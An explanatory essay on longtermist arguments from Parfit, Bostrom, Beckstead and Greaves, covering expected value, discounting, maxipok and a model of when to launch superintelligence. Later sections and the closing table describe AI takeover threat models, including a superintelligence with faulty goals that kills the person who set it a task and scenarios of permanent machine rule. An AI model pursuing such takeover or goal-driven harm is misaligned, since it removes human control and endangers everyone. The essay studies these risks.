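# From astronomical waste and maxipok to strong longtermism: how the argument was rebuilt, and what it says about AI risk

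## What the arguments are about, and the terms they use

Strong longtermism is the thesis that the most important feature of what we do today is its effect on the far future. The argument is that the future could hold vastly more lives than the present, that those lives matter as much as ours, and that effects on them should therefore dominate our choices. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued along these lines in 2003, concluding that utilitarians, who judge actions by the welfare they produce, should put reducing existential risk above everything else. An existential risk is a risk of existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of the potential for a good future. Bostrom also condensed this advice into a rule of thumb, maxipok, under which anyone pursuing the impartial good should maximise the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe.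 Nick Beckstead, and later Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, rebuilt the argument as academic philosophy.

Artificial intelligence enters these arguments as one of several things that might determine how the future goes. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, 2021) lists guiding the development of AI alongside reducing extinction risk, preventing climate change and investing money for later use. Critics have disputed nearly every step in the argument for these priorities. Some doubt that the future will be as large as longtermists suppose, or that anyone can steer it. Others deny that it is a loss when a life never begins.

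### Expected value

Nobody knows how many people will live after us. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) compare 5,000 years of recorded history with the more than 200,000 years still to come if humanity lasts as long as a typical mammalian species, or the billion years if it lasts until the Earth is no longer habitable. To reason about such a wide range, longtermists use expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. For example, a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning £300 has an expected value of £3 (0.01 × £300).

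Greaves and MacAskill, writing with Thornley, estimate the expected number of future people by weighting a very large population by a small chance that it will exist. If humanity survives for a billion years, or ten million centuries, with ten billion people living in each century, there will be 10¹⁷ people. Even a 0.1% chance of surviving that long gives an expected 10¹⁴, or 100 trillion, future people, more than 10,000 times the number alive now. Greaves and colleagues call the estimate conservative because it leaves out settlement of other solar systems, and they think it hubristic to be more than 99.9% sure that we will not last that long.

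The 100 trillion comes entirely from the one case in a thousand where humanity survives the full billion years; the calculation counts nobody in the other 999. So a person who thinks humanity will almost certainly be gone within ten thousand years can consistently accept the figure. To reduce the expected number to ten billion people, roughly the present population, a sceptic would have to put the chance of surviving that long at one in ten million, which is a very confident claim about the distant future. Philosophers also disagree about whether chances so small should govern anyone's choices.

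### Better outcomes and obligatory acts

An axiology is a theory of which outcomes are better than others. It doesn't by itself settle what a person ought to do, because an act can lead to a better outcome without being a duty. Greaves and colleagues imagine someone walking past a shallow pond when a child asks for her football back. Suppose the child's joy is worth 3 and the walker's ruined clothes are a loss of 2. Wading in would then make the world better by 1, yet few of us would say that the walker does wrong by staying dry. Now suppose the child is drowning, and her life is worth 10,000 on the same scale. The walker would still lose 2 by wading in, but hardly anyone would deny the duty to do so.

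From this pair of cases they draw a principle: when the best option is much better than the rest and requires comparatively little extra sacrifice from the agent, the agent must take it. They need something like it because showing that far-future effects matter most to the *value* of an act would not show that anyone has to act accordingly. For the same reason, *Summary*, Thornley's digest of the 2021 paper, separates the paper's axiological claim, about the value of our actions, from its deontic claim, about what we should do. A reader can accept the first and reject the second, for instance by holding that we owe more to people we know.

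### Total and person-affecting views

How bad it would be for humanity to end depends heavily on whether creating a happy person does good. Suppose a village has 100 people, each with a welfare of 10. One policy raises everyone's welfare to 11. Another leaves it unchanged but leads to 50 more births, with each new villager also having a welfare of 10. On the total utilitarian axiology, an outcome is better the greater the sum of welfare in it, whoever exists, so the second policy is better, with a total of 1,500 against 1,100. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. The first policy is then better, because the 100 existing villagers would lose by staying at 10, while the 50 would lose nothing by never being born. Greaves and colleagues describe the person-affecting approach as caring "about making lives good but not about making good lives", and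 they concede that on this approach extinction "would not be so bad".

Both views have well-known problems, and the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit gave the classic statement of them. The total view implies what he called the Repugnant Conclusion in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A billion people with an excellent welfare of 100 each have a total welfare of 100 billion. A trillion people with lives barely worth living, at 0.2 each, have a total of 200 billion, so the second world is better on this view.

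Person-affecting views face the Non-Identity Problem. Suppose a country adopts a risky energy policy that causes a catastrophe some centuries later. The policy also changes how people live, whom they meet and when they have children, so it eventually changes who exists. The victims of the catastrophe would never have been born under the safer policy. If their lives were worth living until disaster struck, the risky policy was not worse for any of them, and a person-affecting principle gives no ground for complaint. Parfit took this to show that we need a principle about the quality and quantity of lives, rather than about what is good or bad for the particular people our acts affect. He called the principle he was looking for Theory X, and admitted that he had not found one that avoided the Repugnant Conclusion.

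### Discounting future welfare

Even if the total view is right and the future is long, the argument fails if later lives count for less. Discounting future welfare means reducing the weight of a benefit or harm by a fixed percentage for each year until it occurs. At 5%, a harm that counts as 100 today counts as 95 next year, about 60 in ten years and 0.6 in a century. Greaves and colleagues ask us to choose between saving one person from torture ten years from now and saving two people from torture a hundred years from now. They think it clear that we should save the two. Someone who discounts at 5%, or even at 1%, has to save the one. At 1%, the extra ninety years reduce the combined weight of the two victims to about 0.8 times that of the one.

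Any positive discount rate, held constant for ever, limits how much all future lives can count, and the usual rates set that limit very low. At ten billion lives a century, there are 100 million a year. If each year's lives count for 5% less than those of the year before, the weights 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² and so on never add up to more than 20. An endless future would then count for no more than two billion lives, a quarter of the number of people alive now. At a 1% rate, the limit is ten billion.

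Parfit attacked the practice with a case about nuclear waste. At a 5% discount rate, he wrote, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 400 years. He was rounding up, though the exact result is no easier to accept. It is about 0.8 billion if the weight shrinks by 5% each year, and about 0.3 billion under the economists' usual convention of dividing by 1.05.

He accepted that there are good reasons to care less about some later events. Later money is worth less because of inflation, and Greaves and colleagues add that a pound does less good for richer people. Some later harms are also less probable. If we expect someone to invent a cure for radiation sickness within four centuries, an escape of radiation in 400 years is less likely to kill, so we should worry about it less. But this is a discount for improbability, and a death that does occur in 400 years matters as much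 as one next year. Predictions also do not become less reliable at a steady percentage a year.

Economists also appeal to opportunity costs. To compensate a child born in twenty years with a genetic deformity, a government might need to set aside only a tenth of what it needs for a child born next year, since the money can grow in the meantime. Parfit agreed that compensating the later child costs less, but pointed out that this is irrelevant if the government isn't going to pay compensation. In that case, the later deformity is just as bad as the earlier one.

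Most writers on both sides of the longtermism debate accept this much. But the philosopher Andreas Mogensen has argued that common-sense morality lets us favour our closer kin, and that we may therefore give each generation somewhat less weight than the one before it.

### Parfit's two wars

The later literature descends from a comparison at the end of Parfit's book. He asks the reader to consider three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would say that the larger difference lies between peace and the first war, but he believed that the difference between the two wars was "very much greater". The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If that whole possible history were a day, what has happened so far would take up less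 than half a second.

With today's population of about eight billion, the first war kills 7.92 billion people and the second kills 80 million more. On a person-affecting view that counts only people alive at the time of the war, the step from peace to the first war is 99 times worse than the step from the first war to the second. The total view also counts the 100 trillion expected future people, which makes the second step more than 12,000 times worse than the first. If we discount those future people at 5% a year, the first step is worse again, because the entire future is then worth at most two billion lives. The intuition Parfit was correcting, that the first step is worse, is therefore quite defensible if we accept either the person-affecting view or discounting, both of which he rejected.

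Parfit's conclusion can also be reached without the total view. He named two groups who would agree with him. Classical utilitarians would object to the vast reduction in the possible sum of happiness. People who see little value in the mere sum of happiness, and care instead about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world, would object because the highest achievements of these kinds lie in future centuries. Longtermists can use this second argument, which Parfit published in 1984, without relying on utilitarianism.

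Parfit assumed that the survivors of the first war would recover. Eighty million people with wrecked cities and a damaged climate might rebuild within a few centuries. If they never did, the first war would cause most of the loss that the second one causes, and the gap between the two would shrink. Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers that case, since it includes a permanent and drastic loss of potential as well as extinction.

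The comparison is also purely axiological. Parfit ranked the outcomes by value, but he attached no probability to either war and recommended no policy. To get from his ranking to strong longtermism, one must also show that people can now change the odds of such a catastrophe, or change the far future in some other lasting way, and that doing so is better than the best alternative use of their money and time. The deontic version also requires showing that they are obliged to do it.

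### The texts and the two institutes

Bostrom set out the category of existential risk in 2002, made the argument about astronomical waste in 2003, and returned to both in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* in 2013. Beckstead's doctoral dissertation, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, also dates from 2013, and Greaves and Tarsney cite its opening pages for the thesis of strong longtermism in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*. Greaves and MacAskill circulated *The Case for Strong Longtermism* as a work in progress in September 2019 and revised it in June 2021. It was eventually published as a book chapter, not a journal article, in *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025), which Oxford University Press released on 2 September 2025. In January 2026, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) kept strong longtermism but argued against maxipok in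 *Beyond Existential Risk*.

Much of this work came out of two research institutes at Oxford, both now closed. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005 and directed it until it closed on 16 April 2024. The Faculty of Philosophy had frozen the institute's hiring and fundraising, then declined to renew the remaining contracts. According to *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute*, a report on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, the faculty had not made public its reasons for the freeze. At the Global Priorities Institute, founded in 2018, philosophers, economists and psychologists studied how to do the most good. Greaves was its first director, and the economist Eva Vivalt succeeded her. It closed at the end of July 2025, about five weeks before the book came out.

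## Bostrom's astronomical waste argument of 2003

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), a seven-page article in the journal *Utilitas*, gives utilitarians advice about what to do, whereas Parfit had only ranked two wars by how bad they would be. Stars are burning up their fuel and the energy is going unused, when an advanced civilisation could use it to support people living happy lives. Each year we delay settling space therefore has an opportunity cost, which is the lives that people would otherwise have lived there. Bostrom first estimates this loss, which seems to show that utilitarians should speed up technology, and then argues that they should care far more about making it safe.

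### Counting the lives lost to delay

Bostrom estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars. He supposes that a civilisation with advanced nanotechnology could draw 10⁴² computer operations per second from each star. The supercluster could then support 10¹³ × 10⁴² = 10⁵⁵ operations per second. A human brain performs at most about 10¹⁷ operations per second, and Bostrom thinks simulating a person's surroundings would take little more. Dividing 10⁵⁵ by 10¹⁷ gives 10³⁸ human minds running at once.

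If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay means about 10³⁸ fewer lives. A century has about 3 × 10⁹ seconds, so the loss is about 3 × 10²⁸ lives per second, which Bostrom rounds up to 10²⁹.

Many readers will doubt that a simulated person is a person, so Bostrom also gives an estimate for biological humans. If ten billion people could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people. Each second of delay would then lose about 30 trillion lives, which he states more cautiously as "over ten trillion". This is far below the first estimate, but 10²³ people per century is still a million times the 10¹⁷ that Greaves and colleagues estimated for a billion years of life on Earth.

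Milan Ćirković had estimated a larger loss of at least 10⁴⁶ lives per century, based on the rate at which entropy increases. Bostrom rejects this as a lower bound because it assumes that a civilisation could use all the lost entropy, and no known technology comes close to that. He adds that the exact figures don't matter for his purposes as long as they are huge. Even on the biological estimate, bringing space settlement forward by a single second would create more than ten trillion lives, a benefit few charities could match.

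### From speed to safety

Bostrom thinks this conclusion is wrong because it overlooks the chance that we never settle space. We would lose only the beginning of the settled era through a delay, but all of it in an existential catastrophe.

He states the result of the comparison without the working, but it is easy to reconstruct. Let *T* be the number of years that the settled era would last if it began on time, and *p* the probability that it begins. A delay of *D* years shortens the era to *T* − *D*, since the stars burn out on the same date regardless. Suppose that the delay also raises the probability of success by Δ*p*. It is worth accepting if

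(*p* + Δ*p*)(*T* − *D*) > *pT*, or equivalently *D* < *T*Δ*p* / (*p* + Δ*p*).

Galaxies last for billions of years. If we take *T* to be one billion years and Δ*p* to be one percentage point, the acceptable delay is at least 10 million years, and nearly 20 million if the chance of success started at 50%. This agrees with Bostrom's claim that one percentage point less existential risk is worth a delay of over 10 million years. Any delay we could realistically cause would last years or decades.

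The number of lives per year appears on both sides of the inequality and cancels out. So the choice between speed and safety depends on how long the future could last relative to the delay, not on whether the supercluster could hold 10³⁸ people or 10²³, or on whether we could ever leave the Earth. The large estimates matter when we compare safety with other causes, such as fighting poverty. Bostrom needs them for his advice that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for utilitarians.

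Bostrom goes slightly too far in saying that "even the slightest effect" on the probability of settlement outweighs any effect on its date. On the assumptions above, a ten-year delay loses as much expected value as a one in 100 million chance of existential catastrophe, so a smaller reduction in risk would not justify a ten-year delay. The EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, an encyclopedia entry on a discussion site for effective altruists, makes the same point using proportions. The universe is about ten billion years old, so we should expect to lose no more than about one part in ten billion of its potential each year, or a billionth in a decade. A 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe over that decade means an expected loss of a thousandth, a million times more. The entry also warns that many later writers use "astronomical waste" to mean the loss from extinction, while Bostrom meant the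 loss from delay.

### The premises

Bostrom assumes that the future lives would be worth living. He calls this a weak assumption, since most people think lives today are typically worthwhile. A civilisation able to settle the supercluster could also presumably provide at least tolerable conditions. He further assumes that welfare adds up, so that one person's happiness counts the same however many others are happy, and that we shouldn't discount future welfare.

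Bostrom thinks that people who reject utilitarianism can still accept much of this. Someone might hold that a good life consists of meaningful relationships, noble character and the appreciation of beauty, as well as pleasure. Delay would cost us a vast number of good lives in that sense too. Someone else might value diversity, which may grow more slowly as the population rises. Bostrom says the conclusion still holds for her if some significant part of what she values adds up across people. He also says that it survives "some degree of time-discounting", but he doesn't give a rate.

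He makes these concessions while arguing that delay is a serious loss, before he turns to safety, where the concession about discounting is much harder to make. At a constant rate of 1% a year, postponing the whole future by one year reduces its value by 1%, so cutting risk by one percentage point is worth about one year of delay, not 10 million. For the same cut to justify a ten-year delay, the rate would have to be below about 0.1%. Partial aggregation strengthens the case for safety over speed, because if additional lives add less and less value, losing the first few years of a very long era matters even less. But it also makes the total at stake smaller, which weakens the claim that safety beats every other cause.

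Bostrom gives little or no defence of his other premises. He assumes that settling space is feasible and that we should maximise expected value, even when the probabilities are small. In the main argument he also assumes that creating happy people is good, but he drops this premise in his last section. He sets aside the possibility that our actions affect infinitely many people. He limits his estimate to one supercluster partly because the larger the region, the more likely it is that other civilisations will have settled part of it before we could arrive.

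The argument also depends on reductions in risk having lasting benefits. If we survive this century but face a 1% chance of existential catastrophe in every later century, even after settling space, humanity could expect to last only about another 10,000 years. Reducing risk today by one percentage point would then be worth a delay of about a century, 100,000 times less than Bostrom's figure. He writes of the probability that settlement will "eventually" occur, but he does not argue in the paper that a civilisation would be safe once it had spread.

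### If only existing people matter

In his last section, Bostrom considers a utilitarian with a person-affecting view, who cares about people alive today and people who will exist whatever we do. He notes that the second group is almost empty in practice, for the reason behind Parfit's Non-Identity Problem, and consists mainly of those already in the womb.

What a person-affecting utilitarian should do depends on whether people alive today could live to see space settled. If they couldn't, they would each lose about 40 years of life on average to extinction. For the six billion people alive in 2003, that is 240 billion years. Reducing the risk by one percentage point would save an expected 2.4 billion years, as much as saving 60 million people with 40 years left to live. Bostrom places this in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease. He concludes that in this case she should treat existential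 risk as very important but not overriding, and work on whichever problem she is best placed to solve.

But Bostrom thinks we should take seriously the possibility that some of us will live that long. There might be a technological "singularity", a period of explosive progress that many writers expect once machines surpass human intelligence, or nanotechnology might allow doctors to stop ageing. Because technological forecasts are so unreliable, he argues, it would be overconfident to put the chance of such a breakthrough in our time below 1%.

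A galaxy's resources might not do an individual much good, and Bostrom concedes that Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically happier than people with far less money. Advanced technology might change this by turning resources into greater mental capacities and much longer lives. If so, a 1% chance of a billion years of excellent life is worth 10 million years in expectation.

On these assumptions, the person-affecting utilitarian has a much stronger reason to prevent extinction, since extinction would destroy existing people's chance of an enormous benefit. She also has a reason to hurry, because existing people gain nothing from a settlement that begins after they have died. Bostrom concludes that a total utilitarian should always choose safety over speed, while a person-affecting utilitarian has to balance the risk that people die of old age against the risk that a catastrophe kills everyone.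 He doesn't say how to balance them.

In the 2003 paper, Bostrom treats AI only as something to hope for. Computers could run simulated people, and the singularity might arrive soon enough to save people alive today. He discusses no particular existential risks and refers readers to his 2002 paper for those, so the argument does not single out AI as a danger.

### The 2026 paper on timing

In the working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) returns to the interests of existing people. He considers when to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, if it might cure ageing but might also kill everyone. He compares launching it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, given that about 170,000 people already die every day.

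His simplest model compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. With superintelligence, medicine might keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy twenty-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or when *x* is below 97%. This limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure, and falls to 33% if superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives.

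In reality we could also wait while researchers make AI safer. In Bostrom's next model, each year of waiting brings a 2.5% chance of dying first (*m₀* = 1/40). After a successful launch, the yearly risk of death falls to *m₁* = 1/1,400. The risk of catastrophe at launch starts at *p₀* and shrinks at a continuous rate *r*. The best time to launch is

*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p₀*(*m₀* + *r*) / (*m₀* − *m₁*)],

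or immediately if this is negative. For instance, if the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, *r* is about 0.105 and the formula gives about eight months. The table shows how long Bostrom's model recommends waiting in a range of cases.

| Yearly reduction in risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
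| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

Under the formula, we should launch once the risk has fallen to (*m₀* − *m₁*)/(*m₀* + *r*), however high it was at first. If the risk falls by 10% a year, this threshold is about 19%. At that level, waiting another year makes the launch about two percentage points safer, but the chance of dying in the meantime cancels out the gain. The threshold is higher when safety research is slower, and if the risk falls by only 1% a year, it is 69%.

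Some of these recommendations depend heavily on the assumptions. If the initial risk is 50% and falls by 1% a year, the best choice in the basic model is to launch now. If we discount later years of life by 3% a year, the best choice is to wait 29 years. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, launching now is best again. If we also assume that extra years matter less to people who already expect a long life, the best wait is 4.4 years. When the risk falls by 10% a year instead, the same changes only move the best wait between about 7 and 11 years.

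### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest during a pause between building artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most tasks, and deploying it widely, because researchers could then study the actual system and use it to help them. He assumes that the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for the first three or four months of the pause, 25% for the next year, and then 5% and eventually 2%.

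Suppose AGI is five years away, the initial risk is 50%, and the risk falls by 5% a year until AGI arrives. The best policy in Bostrom's model is then to pause for 1.3 years before deployment. If decision-makers can also accelerate development, the best policy is to skip the five years entirely and then pause for the same 1.3 years. Bostrom sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also considers safety tests that let developers delay a launch when the results are bad. In the five-year scenario, starting from great uncertainty about the risk, these tests lengthen the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years but lower the average risk at launch only from 20% to 17%.

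The case for rushing to AGI depends partly on an assumed burst of progress at the end, for which Bostrom gives a plausible explanation but no data. His main models also assume that all the danger from AI comes at launch. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives a condition for choosing between an early and a late pause when development itself is dangerous. A late pause has the advantage if stronger systems make safety research more productive or if lessons from weaker systems soon become outdated, but it leaves people unprotected from the earlier dangers.

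People also have different interests in the timing. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose from a failed launch and less time to wait, so Bostrom thinks giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier date. A later date would be better if nobody gained much from living past seventy, because the young would then be risking decades of life for little benefit. Bostrom rejects that premise because he thinks people who hold it confuse old age with the illness and loneliness that now accompany it.

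He says none of this implies a particular policy. Nobody controls the date, and he lists many ways an attempted pause might backfire, for instance by driving research into secret military programmes or by becoming a permanent ban.

### Objections to the 2026 paper

In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, Jan Kulveit objected that existing people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives, since they also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that the paper does discuss concern for children, which favours waiting, but that people also love their parents, which favours haste. He agreed that the wish for humanity to survive needed a separate analysis.

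Including that wish in the simplest model changes the result less than one might expect. Suppose a woman with 40 years left values humanity's survival as much as 1,400 more years of her own life, and humanity is sure to survive if nobody launches superintelligence. She should still accept a launch if (1 − *x*) × 2,800 > 1,440, which means a risk of up to 49%. Her limit would fall to 10% only if she valued humanity's survival as much as 12,200 years of her own life. The limit stays high mostly because the model treats a life of 1,400 years as 35 times as good as one of 40. Bostrom acknowledges that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and immediate death, though the model implies they should be indifferent.

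Another commenter argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have bet humanity's existence on tenuous hopes of immortality, and we might never have been born. This is slightly unfair, since the simplest model rejects any gamble with less than a 3% chance of success. But under that model, a medieval king with a 4% chance should have gone ahead, and our own existence would have counted for nothing in his decision. Anyone who finds that unacceptable has a reason to reject the person-affecting view, at least as the only basis for such a choice.

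The 97% limit has another problem, because Bostrom says in a note that the risk can stand for the expected fraction of people who die as well as the chance that everyone does. On the first reading, a launch certain to kill 96% of people would fall within the limit, so long as the rest lived for 1,400 years. Bostrom has replied that the calculation shows only when a launch raises average life expectancy, not that such risks are acceptable, though his table of these limits is headed "Acceptable AI-risk".

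Kulveit also predicted that people would quote the surgery analogy and the harbour slogan in support of acceleration and forget the assumptions behind them. Bostrom thought this plausible. He said he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct or as his own overall position, and was working out what follows from one view that might form part of a more complicated ethics.

He left the total utilitarian's side of the question for future work that, he wrote, "might never get done". The 2003 paper's reasoning gives a rough answer for the earlier example of a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year. If the future could last a billion years, a total utilitarian should keep waiting until another year reduces the risk by only about one in a billion, which takes about 160 years, compared with eight months on the person-affecting view.

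This assumes that nothing else threatens humanity while we wait. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, weighed the danger of launching AI against the other existential risks that build up during a delay. If those other risks come to 0.1% a year, the total utilitarian's wait falls to about 29 years, and the risk at launch is a little under 1%. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and he warned that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to accept more risk.

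## Maxipok, and Beckstead's objection to it

Bostrom's 2003 argument for safety over speed described no specific dangers because he had surveyed them a year earlier in *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002). That paper sorted risks by how many people they threaten and by whether those people could recover. A recession in one country is local and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are both global and terminal, because they would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would not be an existential risk, however horrible, because humanity could recover from it.

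Bostrom listed eleven ways intelligent life might end suddenly, roughly in order of probability. The deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, followed by nuclear war, the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in, and a badly programmed superintelligence. His example of the last is a machine that turns the solar system into a calculator to solve a mathematical problem, killing the person who asked. He also listed superintelligence among the ways civilisation might survive but achieve very little, because the machine has faulty goals or a small group controls it. He still wanted superintelligence early, because it could help us with other dangers, especially nanotechnology.

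Bostrom's subjective opinion was that it would be misguided to put the total probability of existential disaster below 25%. Because so much is at stake, he suggested that anyone acting out of concern for humanity as a whole adopt maxipok, the rule of maximizing the probability of an "okay" outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster.

### Four ways to lose the future

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, kept the rule almost word for word but revised the definition of existential risk. It became a risk that threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The words "premature" and "desirable" are new. Under this definition, a civilisation that uses its time well and dies out when the universe can no longer support it has not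 suffered a catastrophe, and a loss of potential counts only if what we lose was worth having.

Bostrom divides existential risks into four classes by how they relate to technological maturity, the stage at which a civilisation's productivity and control over nature are close to the highest feasible. In human extinction, we die out before reaching it. In permanent stagnation, we survive but never reach it, perhaps because civilisation collapses and does not recover, or because a stable world government blocks further progress. In flawed realisation, we reach maturity, but in a way that achieves only a small part of the possible value and that we can't put right afterwards. For example, Bostrom imagines that machines with no conscious experience replace us, leaving a very wealthy future with nobody to enjoy it. In subsequent ruination, we reach maturity with good prospects and then lose them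 for ever, for instance to hostile aliens.

Bostrom thinks we can do nothing about subsequent ruination except reach maturity in good condition. But the chance of it affects how much we gain by surviving until then, and the 2003 paper gave no reason to think that a civilisation would be safe once it had spread. He later argues that no accident on one planet could destroy a civilisation with many self-sustaining colonies, and that a mature civilisation would have few dangerous technologies left to discover and superintelligent advice about the rest. These reasons are plausible, though they would be less reassuring if the colonies fought each other. Part of Bostrom's answer is to classify a civilisation that was bound to splinter and decline as a flawed realisation from the start, rather than as a case of subsequent ruination.

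Extinction and stagnation are matters of fact, but classifying a future as flawed or ruined requires judging how good it is. Bostrom noticed this problem in 2002. If a desirable future must include many of the people alive today, he pointed out, then even a smooth transition to an advanced civilisation in eighty years would be an existential disaster, unless medicine or cryonics kept them alive until then. He left open whether to define "desirable" in this way.

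### The 2013 sums

The astronomical waste paper mainly compared safety with speed. In 2013 Bostrom compared safety with saving lives directly, which requires estimating how many lives are at stake. His lower estimate is 10¹⁶, a tenth of Greaves and colleagues' figure for a billion years on Earth, because he assumes a population of one billion rather than ten billion.

One millionth of one percentage point is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁸, so reducing existential risk by that much is worth 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸, or 100 million, expected lives. Bostrom describes this as a hundred times the value of a million lives.

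He then makes a larger estimate, which includes simulated minds and covers every galaxy we could ever reach. His 2003 estimate covered only the Virgo Supercluster. On his 2003 assumptions about computing, one star could run 10²⁵ minds, which over five billion years would have 5 × 10³⁴ years of experience in total. Bostrom's total is 10⁵⁴ years, or 10⁵² lives of a century each, which implies about 2 × 10¹⁹ stars.

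Even if this figure has only a 1% chance of being right, it leaves 10⁵⁰ expected lives. Bostrom says that reducing existential risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰, is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, which is 10²⁰ lives. But his inputs give 10⁵⁰ × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰, so he understated the result by a factor of ten billion. The error doesn't change his advice, because the advice depends little on the details when the numbers are this large.

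The smaller estimate deserves more attention because it doesn't rely on simulated people or space travel. It does assume that humanity will last the full billion years if it avoids catastrophe. If we give this a 0.1% chance, as Greaves and colleagues did, the same reduction in risk is worth 100,000 lives instead of 100 million. David Thorstad has since challenged the estimate on other grounds. Bostrom doesn't say what such a reduction would cost, and he admits in a note that extremely small chances and infinite values raise unresolved problems.

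Bostrom also considers ordinary good works. If saving a billion lives also raised or lowered existential risk by more than 10⁹ / 10¹⁶, or one in ten million, the effect on risk would matter more than the lives saved. He thinks this indirect effect would almost certainly outweigh the direct one, though he doesn't say whether it would be good or bad. If he is right, we can't dismiss ordinary charity as irrelevant to existential risk.

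### Bostrom's own limits on the rule

Bostrom calls maxipok at best a rule of thumb, since there are clearly moral ends other than preventing existential catastrophe. He limits it to cases where we act out of impersonal concern for humankind, so it doesn't imply that a mother should neglect her children. He thinks the rule is useful because altruism is scarce and people tend to direct it to projects that make them feel good.

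Bostrom also distinguishes maxipok from maximin, the rule that we should choose the action with the best worst-case outcome. We can't eliminate existential risk, so the worst case is extinction whatever we do. Under maximin, we should therefore choose whatever is best assuming that we are about to go extinct, which he says implies that we should all start partying.

In 2013 Bostrom gave reasons to prevent existential catastrophe that do not depend on utilitarianism. One comes from the philosopher Robert Adams, who thinks we owe some loyalty to the future of humanity as a shared project, which a catastrophe would end or drastically curtail. Bostrom adds that we may have a duty to pass on what our ancestors left us. He also argues from moral uncertainty that, since we may be confused about what is valuable, we should try to leave behind a civilisation that is wiser and more capable than ours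 and able to act on what it learns. An existential catastrophe would prevent this. These arguments give us reasons to care about existential risk, but they don't show that reducing it should come before everything else. Bostrom acknowledges that the priority it deserves may vary substantially between moral theories.

Even for an impartial altruist, maxipok can give the wrong answer, because it treats all OK outcomes alike. Suppose there is an 80% chance of an OK outcome, which is worth 100, and that a catastrophe is worth nothing. One policy would raise the chance to 81%. Another would leave it at 80% but make the OK outcome 5% better. Maxipok favours the first policy, even though its expected value is 81 and the second's is 84. How often we face such choices depends on how much OK outcomes differ, and therefore on where we draw the line between an OK outcome and a catastrophe.

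### When is an AI takeover an existential catastrophe?

*Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves 2023), a working paper that *The Monist* published the following year, compares several ways of drawing that line. Human extinction is a poor definition of existential catastrophe, because our species will die out eventually whatever happens, and it would be no disaster if we evolved into something else that was just as capable of living well. The premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life originating on Earth is a better definition, but it leaves out a permanent worldwide dictatorship, or a nuclear war after which a few survivors live at subsistence level and never rebuild.

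To include these cases, Greaves considers defining an existential catastrophe as an event that brings about the loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. She measures that value by what we would lose if humanity went painlessly extinct at once. An event *C* is then an existential catastrophe if

E[V] − E[V after *C*] > α × (E[V] − E[V after immediate extinction]),

where E[V] is the expected value of the world as things stand and α is the fraction that counts as large. Greaves suggests that α might be 90%, but she thinks 50% would also be reasonable. The word "drastic" in Bostrom's definition is vague in the same way.

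"Potential" is harder to define. If it means the best future that is still possible, a nuclear war that left a few million people with almost no chance of recovery would not destroy any potential, because recovery would still be possible. Greaves suggests that, on the best reading of the word, a definition in terms of potential is equivalent to the one in terms of expected value.

The definition matters a great deal for AI. The table's columns show whether each kind of AI takeover counts as an existential catastrophe under four definitions. Humanity's future has an expected value of 100 if AI doesn't take over, and 0 if humanity goes extinct and nothing follows.

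| What follows an AI takeover | Extinction of the human species | Extinction of intelligent, sentient life from Earth | Loss of over 50% of expected value | Loss of over 90% of expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies, and unconscious machines create nothing of value (0) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Everyone dies, and conscious machines build a civilisation as good as ours would have been (100) | Yes | No | No | No |
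| Everyone dies, and conscious machines have a 40% chance of building such a civilisation and otherwise create nothing of value (40) | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| People survive under permanent machine rule, with most of the future's value gone (5) | No | No | Yes | Yes |

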